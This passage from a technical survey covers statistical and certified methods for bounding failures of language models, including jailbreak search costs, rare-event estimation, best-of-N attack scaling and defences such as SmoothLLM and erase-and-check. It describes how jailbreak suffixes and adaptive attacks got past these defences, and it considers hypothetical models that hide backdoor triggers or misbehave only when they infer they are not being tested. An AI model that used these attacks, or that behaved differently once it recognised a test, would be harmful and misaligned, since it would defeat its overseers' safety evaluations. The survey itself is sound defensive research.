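| Claude Fable 5 | none found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, probably over $14,000 |

FAR.AI says that the last two results are "not a certificate of safety". The costs are for an attacker who puts little effort into using its toolkit. For some models, adding expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains that the attacks also didn't adapt to each refusal. The Amazon researchers may have used a method outside the toolkit, so the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 is compatible with FAR.AI's result.

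### What a failed search is worth

Still, a model that survived $14,000 worth of attacks seems more secure than one that the same attacks broke for $58. Most attackers have less skill, time and money than professional testers, and many will give up or be caught before they succeed. Irving argues that making jailbreaks harder reduces harm by delaying attackers and reducing the number who succeed. Nasr and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which a defence isn't really secure if a day's work on a GPU cluster can break it. That standard is right for a claim that nobody can break the model, but a failed search is relevant evidence if the developer claims only that most people who try will fail.

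The strength of this evidence depends on how often the search finds failures that exist. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain kind of failure. If the search finds such failures 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to 9%. With ARCA's detection rate of 11.1% on the brute-force tests, it falls only to 47%. If the failure is a multi-token password and the search never finds those, the probability stays at 50%, however much compute the search uses.

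Testers can use planted failures to estimate a search's detection rate, provided the planted failures resemble the ones they are worried about. Ideally, one team would plant many kinds of trigger in copies of the model and another would search for them without knowing what they were. The rate would still be uncertain for kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

If attacks are sampled at random, a failed search can also bound the share that would work. According to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI tried roughly 1,500 combined attacks, some drawn uniformly at random and others guided by an expert. If all 1,500 had been independent uniform draws and none had worked, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of the possible combinations work. The expert-guided attacks don't count towards such a bound. If the toolkit can produce a million combinations, a 0.2% bound still allows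 nearly 2,000 working attacks. It also doesn't cover methods outside the toolkit.

The 3,700 hours spent testing Constitutional Classifiers produced one full break. If full breaks occur at a steady rate, a similar calculation gives, with 95% confidence, a rate of no more than about one per 780 hours. This bound applies only to further hours from similar testers. An automated attack is a different kind of search, so its success doesn't contradict the bound, but a developer who had applied the bound to all attackers would have been badly misled.

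If independent teams find failures, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose two teams find 20 jailbreaks each, and 4 of them are the same. The first team found a fifth of the second team's jailbreaks, so it may have found about a fifth of all jailbreaks. That suggests a total of around 100. This estimate assumes that every jailbreak is equally easy to find. If some are harder to find, the true total is larger. Irving says that two people who jailbreak the same model never find the same jailbreak. If that is even roughly true, testers have found only a small share of the jailbreaks that exist.

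## What random sampling can bound and how far it can be extrapolated

A random sample of inputs that finds no failures gives an upper bound on how often the model fails on inputs drawn the same way, regardless of how the model works internally. A jailbreak search that finds no failures doesn't by itself give an upper bound on the failure rate. The scenario approach gives a guarantee similar to the random-sample bound when the developer uses the sample to choose the model. The calculation is simpler if the developer finishes the model before anyone draws the sample.

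### The binomial bound

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs in some distribution. Each independent draw is clean with probability 1 − p, so n draws are all clean with probability

(1 − p)^n

If a particular value of p makes this probability less than 5%, a tester who sees a clean run can reject that value with 95% confidence. The highest failure rate that survives is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

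which is very close to 3/n. After 1,000 clean samples from the spike network, the tester can say that the average failure rate is below 0.003. The true rate is 0.001.

A tester who draws 1,000 inputs will often hit the spike, and the standard Clopper–Pearson method still applies when that happens. Its upper bound is the highest failure rate that would produce so few failures at least 5% of the time.

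| Failures in 1,000 draws | Chance of this result on the spike network | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.0047 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.0063 |

All three bounds are correct, but they limit only the average, and the worst case is 1 in every row.

The number of samples needed grows quickly as the target failure rate falls. A tester needs about three million answers with no failures to show that a model fails less than once in a million prompts. A service that handles a billion prompts could still produce a thousand failures at that rate.

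The 95% confidence level also needs care when a developer tests several models. A model with a failure rate of 0.003 has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 1,000 samples. Among 20 such models, the chance that at least one shows no failures is 64%. Releasing that model and quoting the usual 3/n bound would be misleading. Dividing the 5% by 20 corrects for this and raises the bound to about 6/n.

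### Inputs chosen by a search

The formula requires independent draws. An adversarial search breaks this condition, as it does in the scenario approach, because it uses each result to choose the next input. If a gradient search on the spike network stays at 0.2 for 1,000 steps, those steps together provide only one piece of evidence.

A tester can also break the condition while drawing every input at random. If they keep sampling until the last 1,000 answers are clean, they will eventually succeed with any model that sometimes gives clean answers. Rerunning the same prompts after fixing the failures in a sample measures how well the fixes worked on those prompts.

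*Importance sampling* lets a tester concentrate on suspicious inputs and still estimate the average failure rate. The tester draws inputs from a new distribution q instead of the original distribution p. Each failure then counts with a weight of

p(x)/q(x)

An input that is ten times as likely under q as under p counts for a tenth as much. As long as q gives some probability to every input that can cause a failure, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions approaches the true failure rate.

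Here are three ways to sample the spike network, whose failures are between 0.699 and 0.701.

| Where the draws come from | Chance that 1,000 draws miss the spike | Weight of each failure found |
|---|---|---|
| The whole range | 37% | 1 |
| Half from the whole range, half from 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.003% | 0.095 |
| 1% from the whole range, 99% from 0.1 to 0.3 | 99% | 100 |

All three estimates are unbiased. The second is typically within about 30% of the true rate. A single run of the third almost always gives 0. In the rare runs that include a failure, it gives about 0.1, which is a hundred times too high, and these overestimates balance the zeros on average. If the 1% of draws from the whole range were also missing, the third estimate would always be 0.

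In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that the ideal sampling distribution makes all failing inputs more likely by the same factor. If a distribution instead concentrates on a few of them, the others get enormous weights. An attacker needs only one failing input, so a method that is excellent for attacks can be poor for estimating the failure rate.

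A tester can keep a guarantee by taking half of the draws from the original distribution and using a fixed search strategy to choose where the other half come from. Every input then keeps at least half of its original probability, so n draws without a failure bound the failure rate at about 6/n. A poor choice of where to search therefore at most doubles the 3/n bound from sampling only the original distribution. But the search can't bring the bound for a run without failures below 3/n unless the tester knows something about where the failures are.

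### Certifying a distribution of prompts

Someone has to choose the distribution from which a language model's test prompts are drawn. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2025) presents a programming language for specifying such distributions. A program describes the possible prompts as a graph. In a test of long conversations, each node is a question and each edge joins two questions with related meanings, so a random path through the graph is a conversation that stays on topic. The program draws prompts independently, sends them to the model, passes the answers to a judge, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval from the verdicts.

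In one set of tests, models that accept images answered questions about scenes from a driving simulator. These are the 95% intervals for the share of questions Qwen2-VL answered correctly, with 200 scenes per cell.

| Question | Clear weather | Hard rain |
|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Does the vehicle need to stop? | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | 76–88% | 81–91% |

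The first row shows how little we can infer about one distribution from a bound for another. The model, the question and the correct answer (always "yes") are the same in both columns, and only the weather differs. A tester who sampled only clear scenes would have a valid interval for those scenes but no warning about failures in rain.

Chaudhary and colleagues call the result in the rain a critical safety risk, but in their published example the model advises against turning because visibility is poor. A driver might welcome that advice, so the interval is a clearer measure of how often the model is wrong than of how often it is dangerous.

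Chaudhary and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks make models reveal private email addresses. Each prompt combined a real email extract with a random mixture of known jailbreak instructions. For every prompt, a separate program called Beaver computed lower and upper bounds on the probability, over all possible answers, that the model keeps the address private. They then used a formula for averages of numbers between 0 and 1 to extend the results from 50 prompts to the whole distribution of prompts. They repeated this for ten extracts.

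| Probability of keeping the address private | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen-3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|
| All possible answers, average of ten tests | 39–90% | 52–76% |
| One answer per prompt, default settings | 94–99% | 94–99% |

Qwen-3 therefore has at least a 24% chance of revealing an address by the first measure and at most a 6% chance by the second. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the difference to the default settings, which don't cover all the answers the model could generate. A bound measured under one set of sampling settings may not hold if the developer or the user changes them.

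The distribution leaves out all but ten email extracts and every jailbreak that isn't built from the chosen instructions. It also represents an attacker who picks a mixture at random, whereas a real attacker would try many and keep the best. If one mixture in 10,000 always revealed the address, it would raise the average by 0.01 percentage points, and 50 draws would almost certainly miss it.

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical guarantees are the strongest available for deployed language models, because exact verifiers don't scale to them. That may be right, but a guarantee about an average over known jailbreaks doesn't establish whether a determined attacker can succeed.

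### Probabilities too small to sample

If a failure occurs once in a hundred million prompts, a sample of 100,000 gives a bound of 0.003%, which is 3,000 times the true rate. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether a tester with a limited budget can do better, a problem they call *low probability estimation*.

Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tested estimation methods on small transformers with one, two or four layers, using a harmless event to stand in for a catastrophe. The event occurred when the model's top choice for the next token after a random input was one particular token, such as "tree". The inputs came from eight distributions, including strings of English words and fragments of Python code, and each token in an input was independent of the others. For each distribution,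 the researchers chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method got the equivalent of about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would nearly always have returned 0. The researchers found the true probabilities by sampling on a far larger scale.

They compared two families of methods. The first, importance sampling, has two versions. One uses the gradient to find tokens that tend to raise the target's score, and samples those tokens more often at each position. The other takes a random walk through inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score. This second version adapts the GCG jailbreak attack, but records each input's probability under the original distribution to correct for the search.

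The second family extrapolates from the network's activations. Its main method, quadratic logit decomposition, records the final activations for a random sample of inputs and splits each into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into about four billion artificial ones, and counts how many of these would make the model choose the target token.

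For example, suppose the model outputs "tree" only when both parts are unusually large, and each is unusually large once in 1,000 inputs. A sample of 65,000 inputs would contain about 65 unusually large values of each part, but probably no input where both are. Pairing parts from different inputs gives an estimate of one in a million, even if no sampled input produces "tree". The estimate is right if the two parts are independent, but they may not be, since being uncorrelated is a weaker property.

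### Which methods won

Both versions of importance sampling beat the decomposition method on average. A simpler extrapolation, which assumes that the gap between the target's score and the top score follows a bell curve, was barely better than guessing the same number every time. The gradient-based version of importance sampling did better on the smaller models, and the random walk on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center suggests that this is because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens, which the gradient-based version ignores. Results also varied a lot between input distributions.

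The ranking depends partly on how the researchers scored the estimates. They used the Itakura–Saito loss, which in the form given by Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, is equivalent to

r − ln r − 1

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of 0 has an infinite cost. Since the methods often returned 0, Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's output with a fitted curve, and fitting the curve requires the true probabilities of other targets.

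Parulekar and Liu object that a tester wouldn't have those probabilities in practice. They report that importance sampling often finds no failing input for the rarest targets, so its raw estimate is 0. A tester who saw that 0 without the correction might conclude the event never happens. They also point out that importance sampling needs the exact probability of each input under the original distribution. That probability is easy to calculate for independent random tokens, but nobody knows how likely users are to send a particular prompt.

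Their own method uses *splitting*, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a collection of activations, keeps the ones closest to producing the target token, copies them, and moves the copies around at random. It then repeats these steps with a stricter threshold for closeness. If half of the activations survive each round and the event occurs after 20 rounds, the estimate is one half to the power 20, about one in a million.

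With a penalty that treats overestimates and underestimates alike, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. With a heavy penalty for underestimates, the decomposition method could perform best, because it tends to overestimate. That tendency may make it a better choice for catastrophic risks, but its estimates aren't upper bounds, because it can still miss an important failure.

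Another weakness of splitting is that it explores activations that fit a statistical description of real ones, and some of these may not correspond to any input. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that their estimates are unbiased only to the extent that this description is accurate.

### Estimating without finding a failure

Importance sampling performed best in the 2024 comparison, but the Alignment Research Center remains more interested in methods that don't need to find a failure. Its researchers give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from an input but infeasible to reverse. Suppose the model misbehaves when the hash begins with 100 binary zeros. No search will find an input that causes this, but we can treat the hash as random and estimate that about one input in 10³⁰ does.

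Hilton describes a less artificial case, in which a model behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could write fake news articles from 2032, but a capable model might detect an unlikely president or some other inconsistency. They could instead fill in the uncertain details at random. Even if none of these articles is convincing, examining the model might show that it misbehaves when three neurons, each checking a different detail, are all active. If each neuron is active for 1% of the random articles, the estimated risk is one in a million, assuming the neurons activate independently. The developer could then train the model to lower that estimate.

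Even a rough estimate might be enough to distinguish a model that deliberately waits for a chance to cause harm from a harmless one. The Alignment Research Center argues that the first would cause harm much more often than the second would take the same action by accident. Testing on an ordinary sample can't distinguish them if the model recognises the test, because its behaviour on the sample is then weak evidence of its behaviour elsewhere.

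In *Low Probability Estimation*, an essay in a series on the organisation's research, a former researcher there doubts that any of this will work. The essay considers a model that fails when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts, multiplying the three frequencies gives a risk of 8 in a trillion. But real prompts that are unkind may also tend to be untrue. That correlation would come from the people who write the prompts, so examining the model wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

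If none of the 10,000 prompts has all three properties, sampling gives only an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of prompts that do. The estimate that assumes the properties are independent is almost 40 million times lower, and we can't tell from the sample where the true rate lies between the two.

The essay also describes a hypothetical model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody can yet factorise. Testers don't know them, so any distribution they write will give the factors a negligible probability, and even a perfect estimate of the risk on that distribution would be negligible. In deployment, the probability of the factors appearing would jump as soon as somebody factorised the number. The essay accepts that low estimates could still be a useful training signal, but says they would need "some real meaning" before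 they could bound the risk.

The organisation usually replies that its estimates only have to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If a model's behaviour depends on a correlation or a trigger, that information should be somewhere in its weights. The essay's author worked there for a year and still found it unclear what it means for a model to "know" a probability in this sense. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal view, concedes that an estimator built on such assumptions "could have terrible performance". It argues that when an assumption fails, it fails for a reason, which researchers can add to the estimator as advice. This is still a research hope, and testers can't use it to turn today's estimates into guarantees.

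### Progress by 2026

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to simpler networks and the more modest goal of matching random sampling by reasoning from the weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success for multilayer perceptrons (networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next) with random weights and inputs that follow a bell curve. Without running the network, the algorithm starts with the mean and spread of the inputs, calculates the corresponding statistics for the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output.

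On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Using as much computation as N sampling runs, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N with less than 30% error. If N is 100,000, that is a probability of one in ten million. A sample of 100,000 runs with no failures would bound the probability only at 300 times that value.

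This is an advance on the 2024 results, where sampling-based methods did better. But the theoretical guarantee covers only the average error over random weights, so the error on any one network could be larger. Alignment Research Center also says that the method doesn't yet extend to trained networks, where patterns that the algorithm ignores can matter much more. A network with a deliberately hidden backdoor would be an extreme case. The organisation hopes to handle such cases by recording structure as it forms during training, because it may be hidden in the finished weights.

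UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* lists low probability estimation among its open problems, including the need for new methods for Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Another listed question is whether their results could help with eliciting bad contexts, which means searching for hidden situations in which a model would misbehave. The benchmark currently involves single tokens and independent random inputs, while the harms that worry researchers would probably require a long series of actions in response to realistic prompts.

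### Forecasting the riskiest queries

Testers can also extrapolate beyond the sample by measuring the risk of each query separately. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a tester can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear, even when that chance is tiny. Jones and co-authors (2025) forecast rare behaviours by fitting the tail of the distribution of these risks, which covers the riskiest queries in the sample.

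A made-up example shows the logic. Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries and finds this pattern:

- 100 queries have a risk above one in 100 million.
- 10 queries have a risk above one in 10 million.
- 1 query has a risk above one in a million.

Each tenfold step towards rarer queries raises the risk tenfold. If the trend continues, the riskiest of a million queries should have a risk of about one in 1,000. A plain count of failures would not reveal this trend, because all 1,000 queries would probably have produced clean answers.

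The forecast depends on the new queries coming from the same distribution and on the trend continuing. Suppose one query in a million contains a password that always triggers the harmful answer. The sample of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of including such a query, and without one, the measured pattern is the same as if the password didn't exist. The forecast would put the highest risk among a million queries at about 0.001, when it could easily be 1. Tail forecasts are therefore better suited to failures that get gradually more likely from one query to the next than to planted triggers.

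### Repeated attempts

A similar extrapolation predicts how many requests an attacker could get a model to comply with through repeated attempts. In a *best-of-N* attack, the attacker sends N slightly altered copies of a request and succeeds if any answer complies. Several studies had reported that success follows a power law, in which each doubling of the attempts has the same proportional effect, and some had found that this gives way to exponential progress when N is large. If such a law were reliable, a developer could test with a hundred attempts and calculate the success rate for ten thousand.

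Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both findings. The disagreement is about requests that are very hard to break. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, the request survives N independent attempts with probability

(1 − p)^N

The share of requests still unbroken is the average of this expression over all requests. After many attempts, most of the unbroken requests have a p of about 1/N or less. A test with 100 attempts can barely distinguish a request with p = 0.0001 from one that can never be broken, because the first survives 99% of such tests. Yet these requests determine how the curve continues beyond 100 attempts.

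One of the rival fits assumes that p has a Beta distribution across requests. The share of requests with p below some small number then falls as a power of that number, so a substantial number of harder requests always remains, and the curve follows a fixed power law. Biroli instead assumes that the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve across requests. Extremely hard requests are then scarcer, and the curve gets steeper as N increases.

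The difference can be large. Biroli fitted this formula to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. The fitted formula implies that about 37% of requests survive 100 attempts. The exponent, which measures how steeply the curve falls, is about 0.5 at 100 attempts and about 1.5 at 10,000.

| Prediction for 10,000 attempts | Requests still unbroken |
|---|---|
| Fixed power law that matches the curve at 100 attempts | 3.7% |
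| Biroli's formula | 0.4% |

In this case, a developer who relied on the power law would expect about nine times as many requests to survive as Biroli's formula predicts.

Biroli attributes the reported exponential stage to the finite list of test requests. Every list has a hardest request, and once the others are broken, only that one remains. If each attempt has a 0.0005 probability of breaking it, the chance that it remains unbroken is 0.7% after 10,000 attempts and 0.005% after 20,000, an exponential fall. A longer list would probably include harder requests and postpone this stage. The evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out other causes.

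Biroli fitted the new model to data with up to 100 altered copies per request and reports that it predicted the results for 10,000 copies, including on requests left out of the fitting and under two different automated judges. But the experiments covered only small open language models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In most of them, the alterations were random noise added to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the language model, though a version that alters characters in the text showed the same structure.

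The methods make different assumptions about inputs that nobody has tested:

| Method | Assumption about untested inputs |
|---|---|
| Binomial bound | They come from the same distribution as the sample |
| Tail forecast | The same, and the riskiest queries continue the measured trend |
| Fixed power law for repeated attempts | Very hard requests become rarer as a power of p |
| Biroli's model | Very hard requests become rarer faster than any power of p |
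| Exponential curve fitted to a finite list | No request is harder than the hardest one on the list |

The tail forecast depends on the easiest requests to exploit, while the curves for repeated attempts depend on the hardest, so a good fit at one end is little evidence of a good fit at the other. Both the Beta and the bell-curve assumptions give every request some chance of success, which implies that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed on all of them. If a model is completely immune to some requests under this kind of attack, the true curve will level off below 100%, and a short test can't rule that out.

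All the curves for repeated attempts also assume that the attacker doesn't use the results of earlier attempts. Biroli excludes attacks such as GCG for this reason. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed much sooner than the curve predicts, and the curve no longer applies if the attacker switches to a new kind of jailbreak.

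## Certificates offered for language models and their assumptions

A random sample of prompts bounds how often a model fails, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. A certificate would cover every prompt in a stated set. Verifiers based on duality certify small networks by analyzing their weights, but nobody can yet do this for a full-size language model. Most certificates for language models instead treat the model as a black box and rely on random changes to its input.

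### Randomised smoothing

The noise-averaging procedure that Goldwasser and colleagues analysed is an example of *randomised smoothing*, which runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and answers by majority vote. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original model.

For text, the simplest alteration is masking, which blanks out each token independently with probability β. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens of a prompt. In a share β^d of the copies, the mask hides all d of them, and these copies look exactly as they would have without the attack. Only the other copies can get a different result. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, state the resulting bound:

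share of votes after the attack ≥ share before − (1 − β^d)

For example, suppose a detector flags 95% of the masked copies of a harmful request, and the system blocks any request if at least half of its copies are flagged. If β is 0.9, replacing two tokens can affect at most 19% of the copies, so the detector still flags at least 76%. By the same calculation, the system still blocks the request after any five replacements, but six might get it through.

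This calculation holds for every choice of tokens and replacements, so it involves no search. It is a relaxation over models instead of inputs, because it replaces the real detector with the worst possible detector that flags 95% of the copies of the original request. Chen and colleagues find that worst detector for other kinds of random change by solving a knapsack problem. Each possible copy has one probability under the original prompt and another under the attacked one. The worst detector flags the copies that the attack makes rarest relative to the original prompt, until their total probability under the original prompt reaches 95%. They prove that no method can get a better bound from the 95% figure alone.

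For pictures with bell-curve noise of size σ added to each pixel, the same reasoning gives a formula that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. If a share p of the noisy copies get the right label, then after any change of total length d the share is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the right label keeps its majority under any change shorter than 1.16.

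Nobody can run every possible copy, so the starting share must be estimated from a sample. Chen and colleagues use a lower confidence limit for this share, which is valid because a smaller starting share always gives a smaller bound. If the detector flags all of 10 sampled copies, the true share is at least 74% with 95% confidence, and the certificate for masking with β = 0.9 covers two replacements. If it flags all of 1,000 copies, the limit is 99.7% and the certificate covers six replacements.

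Covering longer attacks requires hiding more of the prompt. In the example with a 95% share, covering 20 replacements takes a β of about 0.97. More than half of the masked copies of a 20-token request would then be blank, so the detector could reach 95% only by flagging blank prompts. No better bound would help, because an attacker who can replace all 20 tokens can turn the request into a harmless one.

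### SmoothLLM's certificate

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies smoothing to a chatbot's answers. The system makes several copies of the prompt, changes a few per cent of the characters in each, and sends them to the model. It then checks which answers comply with a harmful request and returns one that agrees with the majority. Without smoothing, the GCG attack, which adds a suffix of optimised characters to the request, succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. With random character replacements and more than six copies, its success rate fell below 1% on both.

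If each altered copy independently resists the jailbreak with probability α, the chance that the vote of N copies resists it is

Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t)

with t running from N/2, rounded up, to N. Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

To calculate α, SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that the suffix is *k-unstable*, which means that the jailbreak stops working if and only if at least k characters of the suffix change. α is then the chance that a random alteration changes k or more of them. If the prompt has m characters, the suffix has s of them and the system alters M, the chance that exactly i of the altered characters are in the suffix is

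C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

(Robey and colleagues print M in the first factor where it should be s, the length of the suffix.) A small adjustment accounts for random replacements that happen to match the original character.

The average prompt in the Llama 2 tests had 168 characters, including a 95-character suffix. Altering 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix.

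| k | One altered copy resists | Vote of ten copies resists |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.1% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 78% | 99% |
| 12 | 9% | 0.1% |

Voting helps if most copies resist and hurts if most don't. If k is above 16, the formula gives a chance of zero because the system never alters that many characters.

The certificate therefore depends entirely on k, and the assumption behind k is very strong. Taken literally, it rules out any other working suffix of the same length that differs in k or more characters. If an attacker finds two working suffixes of equal length for the same request, and they differ in at least k characters, neither is k-unstable. The certificate thus assumes a worst-case claim about the model, the kind of claim it is supposed to establish.

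The voting argument requires only that random alterations break the jailbreak most of the time. Robey and colleagues have good evidence of this for GCG suffixes, where randomly replacing 10% of the characters brought the attack's success rate below 1%. Their evidence is weaker for jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Against PAIR, an attack that rewrites the request, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

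The defence also makes the model less useful. Altering 5% of the characters and using 20 copies lowered Vicuna's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 77.4% to 71.9%.

### Fitting the assumption to attack data

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. As they changed more characters, attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate didn't drop to zero at any particular k. They therefore call a suffix *(k, ε)-unstable* if the jailbreak works with probability at most ε once at least k of its characters have changed. With this weaker assumption, α is at least

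(1 − ε) × the chance that at least k characters of the suffix change

They choose k and ε from a curve fitted to attack results. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with random character replacements, the fitted success rate after k changes is

0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, a developer wants a 95% chance of resisting an attack and accepts an ε of 5%. The curve falls below 5% at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, the suffix has 100, and the system alters 10% of the prompt. At least six alterations then fall in the suffix 98% of the time, so α is at least 0.93. They suggest using ten copies. By the formula, two copies would already give a 99.5% chance of resisting, and ten would give 99.998%.

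These numbers are too optimistic because the definition applies ε to each suffix separately, but the fitted curve is an average over many suffixes. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive every alteration and the other 95% never survive six changes. The average is still 5%, but voting doesn't stop the suffixes that always survive. The attack therefore succeeds about 5% of the time, more than 2,000 times as often as the formula predicts for ten copies. An attacker who can try several suffixes will also keep the ones that survive.

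The curve also levels off at 1.3%, so a developer could not reach an ε of 1% by choosing a larger k. For alterations to a block of neighbouring characters, the curve levels off at 4.3%.

A more basic problem is that the data cover only the jailbreaks that GCG and PAIR found. The theorem is correct for any suffix whose ε is known, but a better search may find suffixes with a higher ε that the certificate doesn't cover. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the altered copies, and they acknowledge that the fitted curve may not carry over to other attacks or models. The certificate therefore converts an attack success rate into a probability of resisting similar attacks, and the true worst-case success rate could be much higher.

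Better searches seem to exist. SmoothLLM's developers had tried an adaptive attack and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues later optimised an attack against complete defended systems and got past SmoothLLM on 32% to 38% of 50 harmful requests, depending on the model. Some of these successes may be false, because their judge counts an answer as a success unless it recognises a refusal. SmoothLLM's developers had noticed that heavily altered prompts often produce responses complaining about unrelated words, which some judges count as jailbreaks. But even if half the successes were false, the rate would be far above the 1% in the original tests.

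### Certificates that don't assume fragile attacks

*Erase-and-check*, which Kumar and co-authors published in 2023, makes no assumption about how easily an attack breaks. A safety filter checks the whole prompt and then shorter versions with tokens erased from the end. The system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens after a harmful request, one of the shorter versions is the original request. A filter that flags this request by itself will therefore also catch the attack, whatever the 20 tokens are. (Strictly, the guarantee is about tokens. If the added text merges with the last token of the request, erasing tokens may not restore the original.)

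The certified detection rate is simply the filter's detection rate on unmodified harmful requests. No attack needs to be run to measure it.

Robey and colleagues, whose SmoothLLM competes with this method, call it promising but say that it needs more computation as the prompt gets longer, making it intractable for most jailbreaks. This seems overstated for suffixes, since covering up to 20 added tokens takes 21 checks, about as many as the 20 copies that SmoothLLM may use. The objection is much stronger if the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, because erasing every combination of up to 20 tokens from a 40-token prompt produces about 600 billion versions.

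More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged each version of a harmless prompt 1% of the time, and these mistakes were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. In practice, the mistakes would probably be correlated, which would make the figure lower.

Chen and colleagues' smoothing bounds also require no assumption about the attack except its size. Chen and colleagues describe three things one could certify: that a detector keeps flagging a harmful request, that a model doesn't begin its answer with "sure" (which many attacks try to force), and that the whole answer is safe. They report certificates only for the detector. To certify that the answer doesn't begin with "sure", they require the probability of avoiding that word to stay above 1 − 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size in tokens. With masking and a vocabulary of 50,000, covering even one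 changed token would require hiding at least 99.998% of the prompt.

Their detector certificates use random replacement tokens instead of blanks. They prove that this never gives a smaller certificate for the same starting share. These are the sizes they certify and the lengths of the attacks the certificates are meant to cover.

| Certificate or attack | Size |
|---|---|
| Certificate for a GPT-4o detector, changes anywhere in the prompt | 2.02 tokens on average |
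| Certificate for a Llama 3 (8B) detector, changes in a region reserved for a suffix | 6.41 tokens on average |
| Suffix in Chen and colleagues' attacks | 20 tokens |
| Average suffix in SmoothLLM's tests | 95 characters on Llama 2, 106 on Vicuna |

At best, the average certificate covers about a third of a 20-token suffix. Certificates are even further from covering jailbreaks that translate the request or rewrite it as a story, because these replace almost every token. Adding a single word at the beginning can also count as a large change, since it moves every later token by one place.

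With 20-token suffixes, Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests against four defences that don't use randomness, and on 12% to 38% against three randomised defences, including SmoothLLM. They don't believe the randomised defences are that much better, and think the randomness mostly hampers the search. A 20-token suffix is long enough to ask for a refusal and an explanation of the danger, and a detector could reasonably let such a request through. The average certificate gives no upper bound for suffixes of this length, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from the attack's result to 100%.

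Their tests also show that attack results can easily mislead even without randomness. Against one defence on Llama 3, a shortened version of the attack succeeded 88% of the time. The success rate fell to 8% when the search optimised against the model without the defence, and to 9% when the search split the text into tokens differently from the deployed system.

### Bounds that cover only small changes

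Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, proves that a model's vulnerability to small changes can't exceed

1 − R

where R is the share of inputs for which no allowed change alters the model's decision. Vulnerability here means the chance that an attack, drawn from some distribution, produces a bad output. The theorem assumes that the attack stays within the allowed changes and that the model never gives bad outputs on unmodified inputs. If it does so with probability β, the bound rises by β.

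If an attack turns an acceptable output into a bad one, the decision has changed, so that input doesn't count towards R. An attack therefore can't succeed on a larger share of inputs than the share on which some allowed change alters the decision. This is true, but to use it a developer needs a lower bound showing that R is large, which a failed search can't establish. Maloyan notes that subtracting the attack success rate from 1 gives, in the limit of many tests, an upper bound on R.

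The thesis also states that the theorem doesn't apply to jailbreaks or prompt injection, which usually change far more than a few characters. For these, it offers a curve fitted to attack data and calls the curve a hypothesis, not a strict bound.

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, starts from the architecture instead. A state space model reads one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the state, which summarises what it has read. In the linear version, each step computes

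new state = A · old state + B · new token

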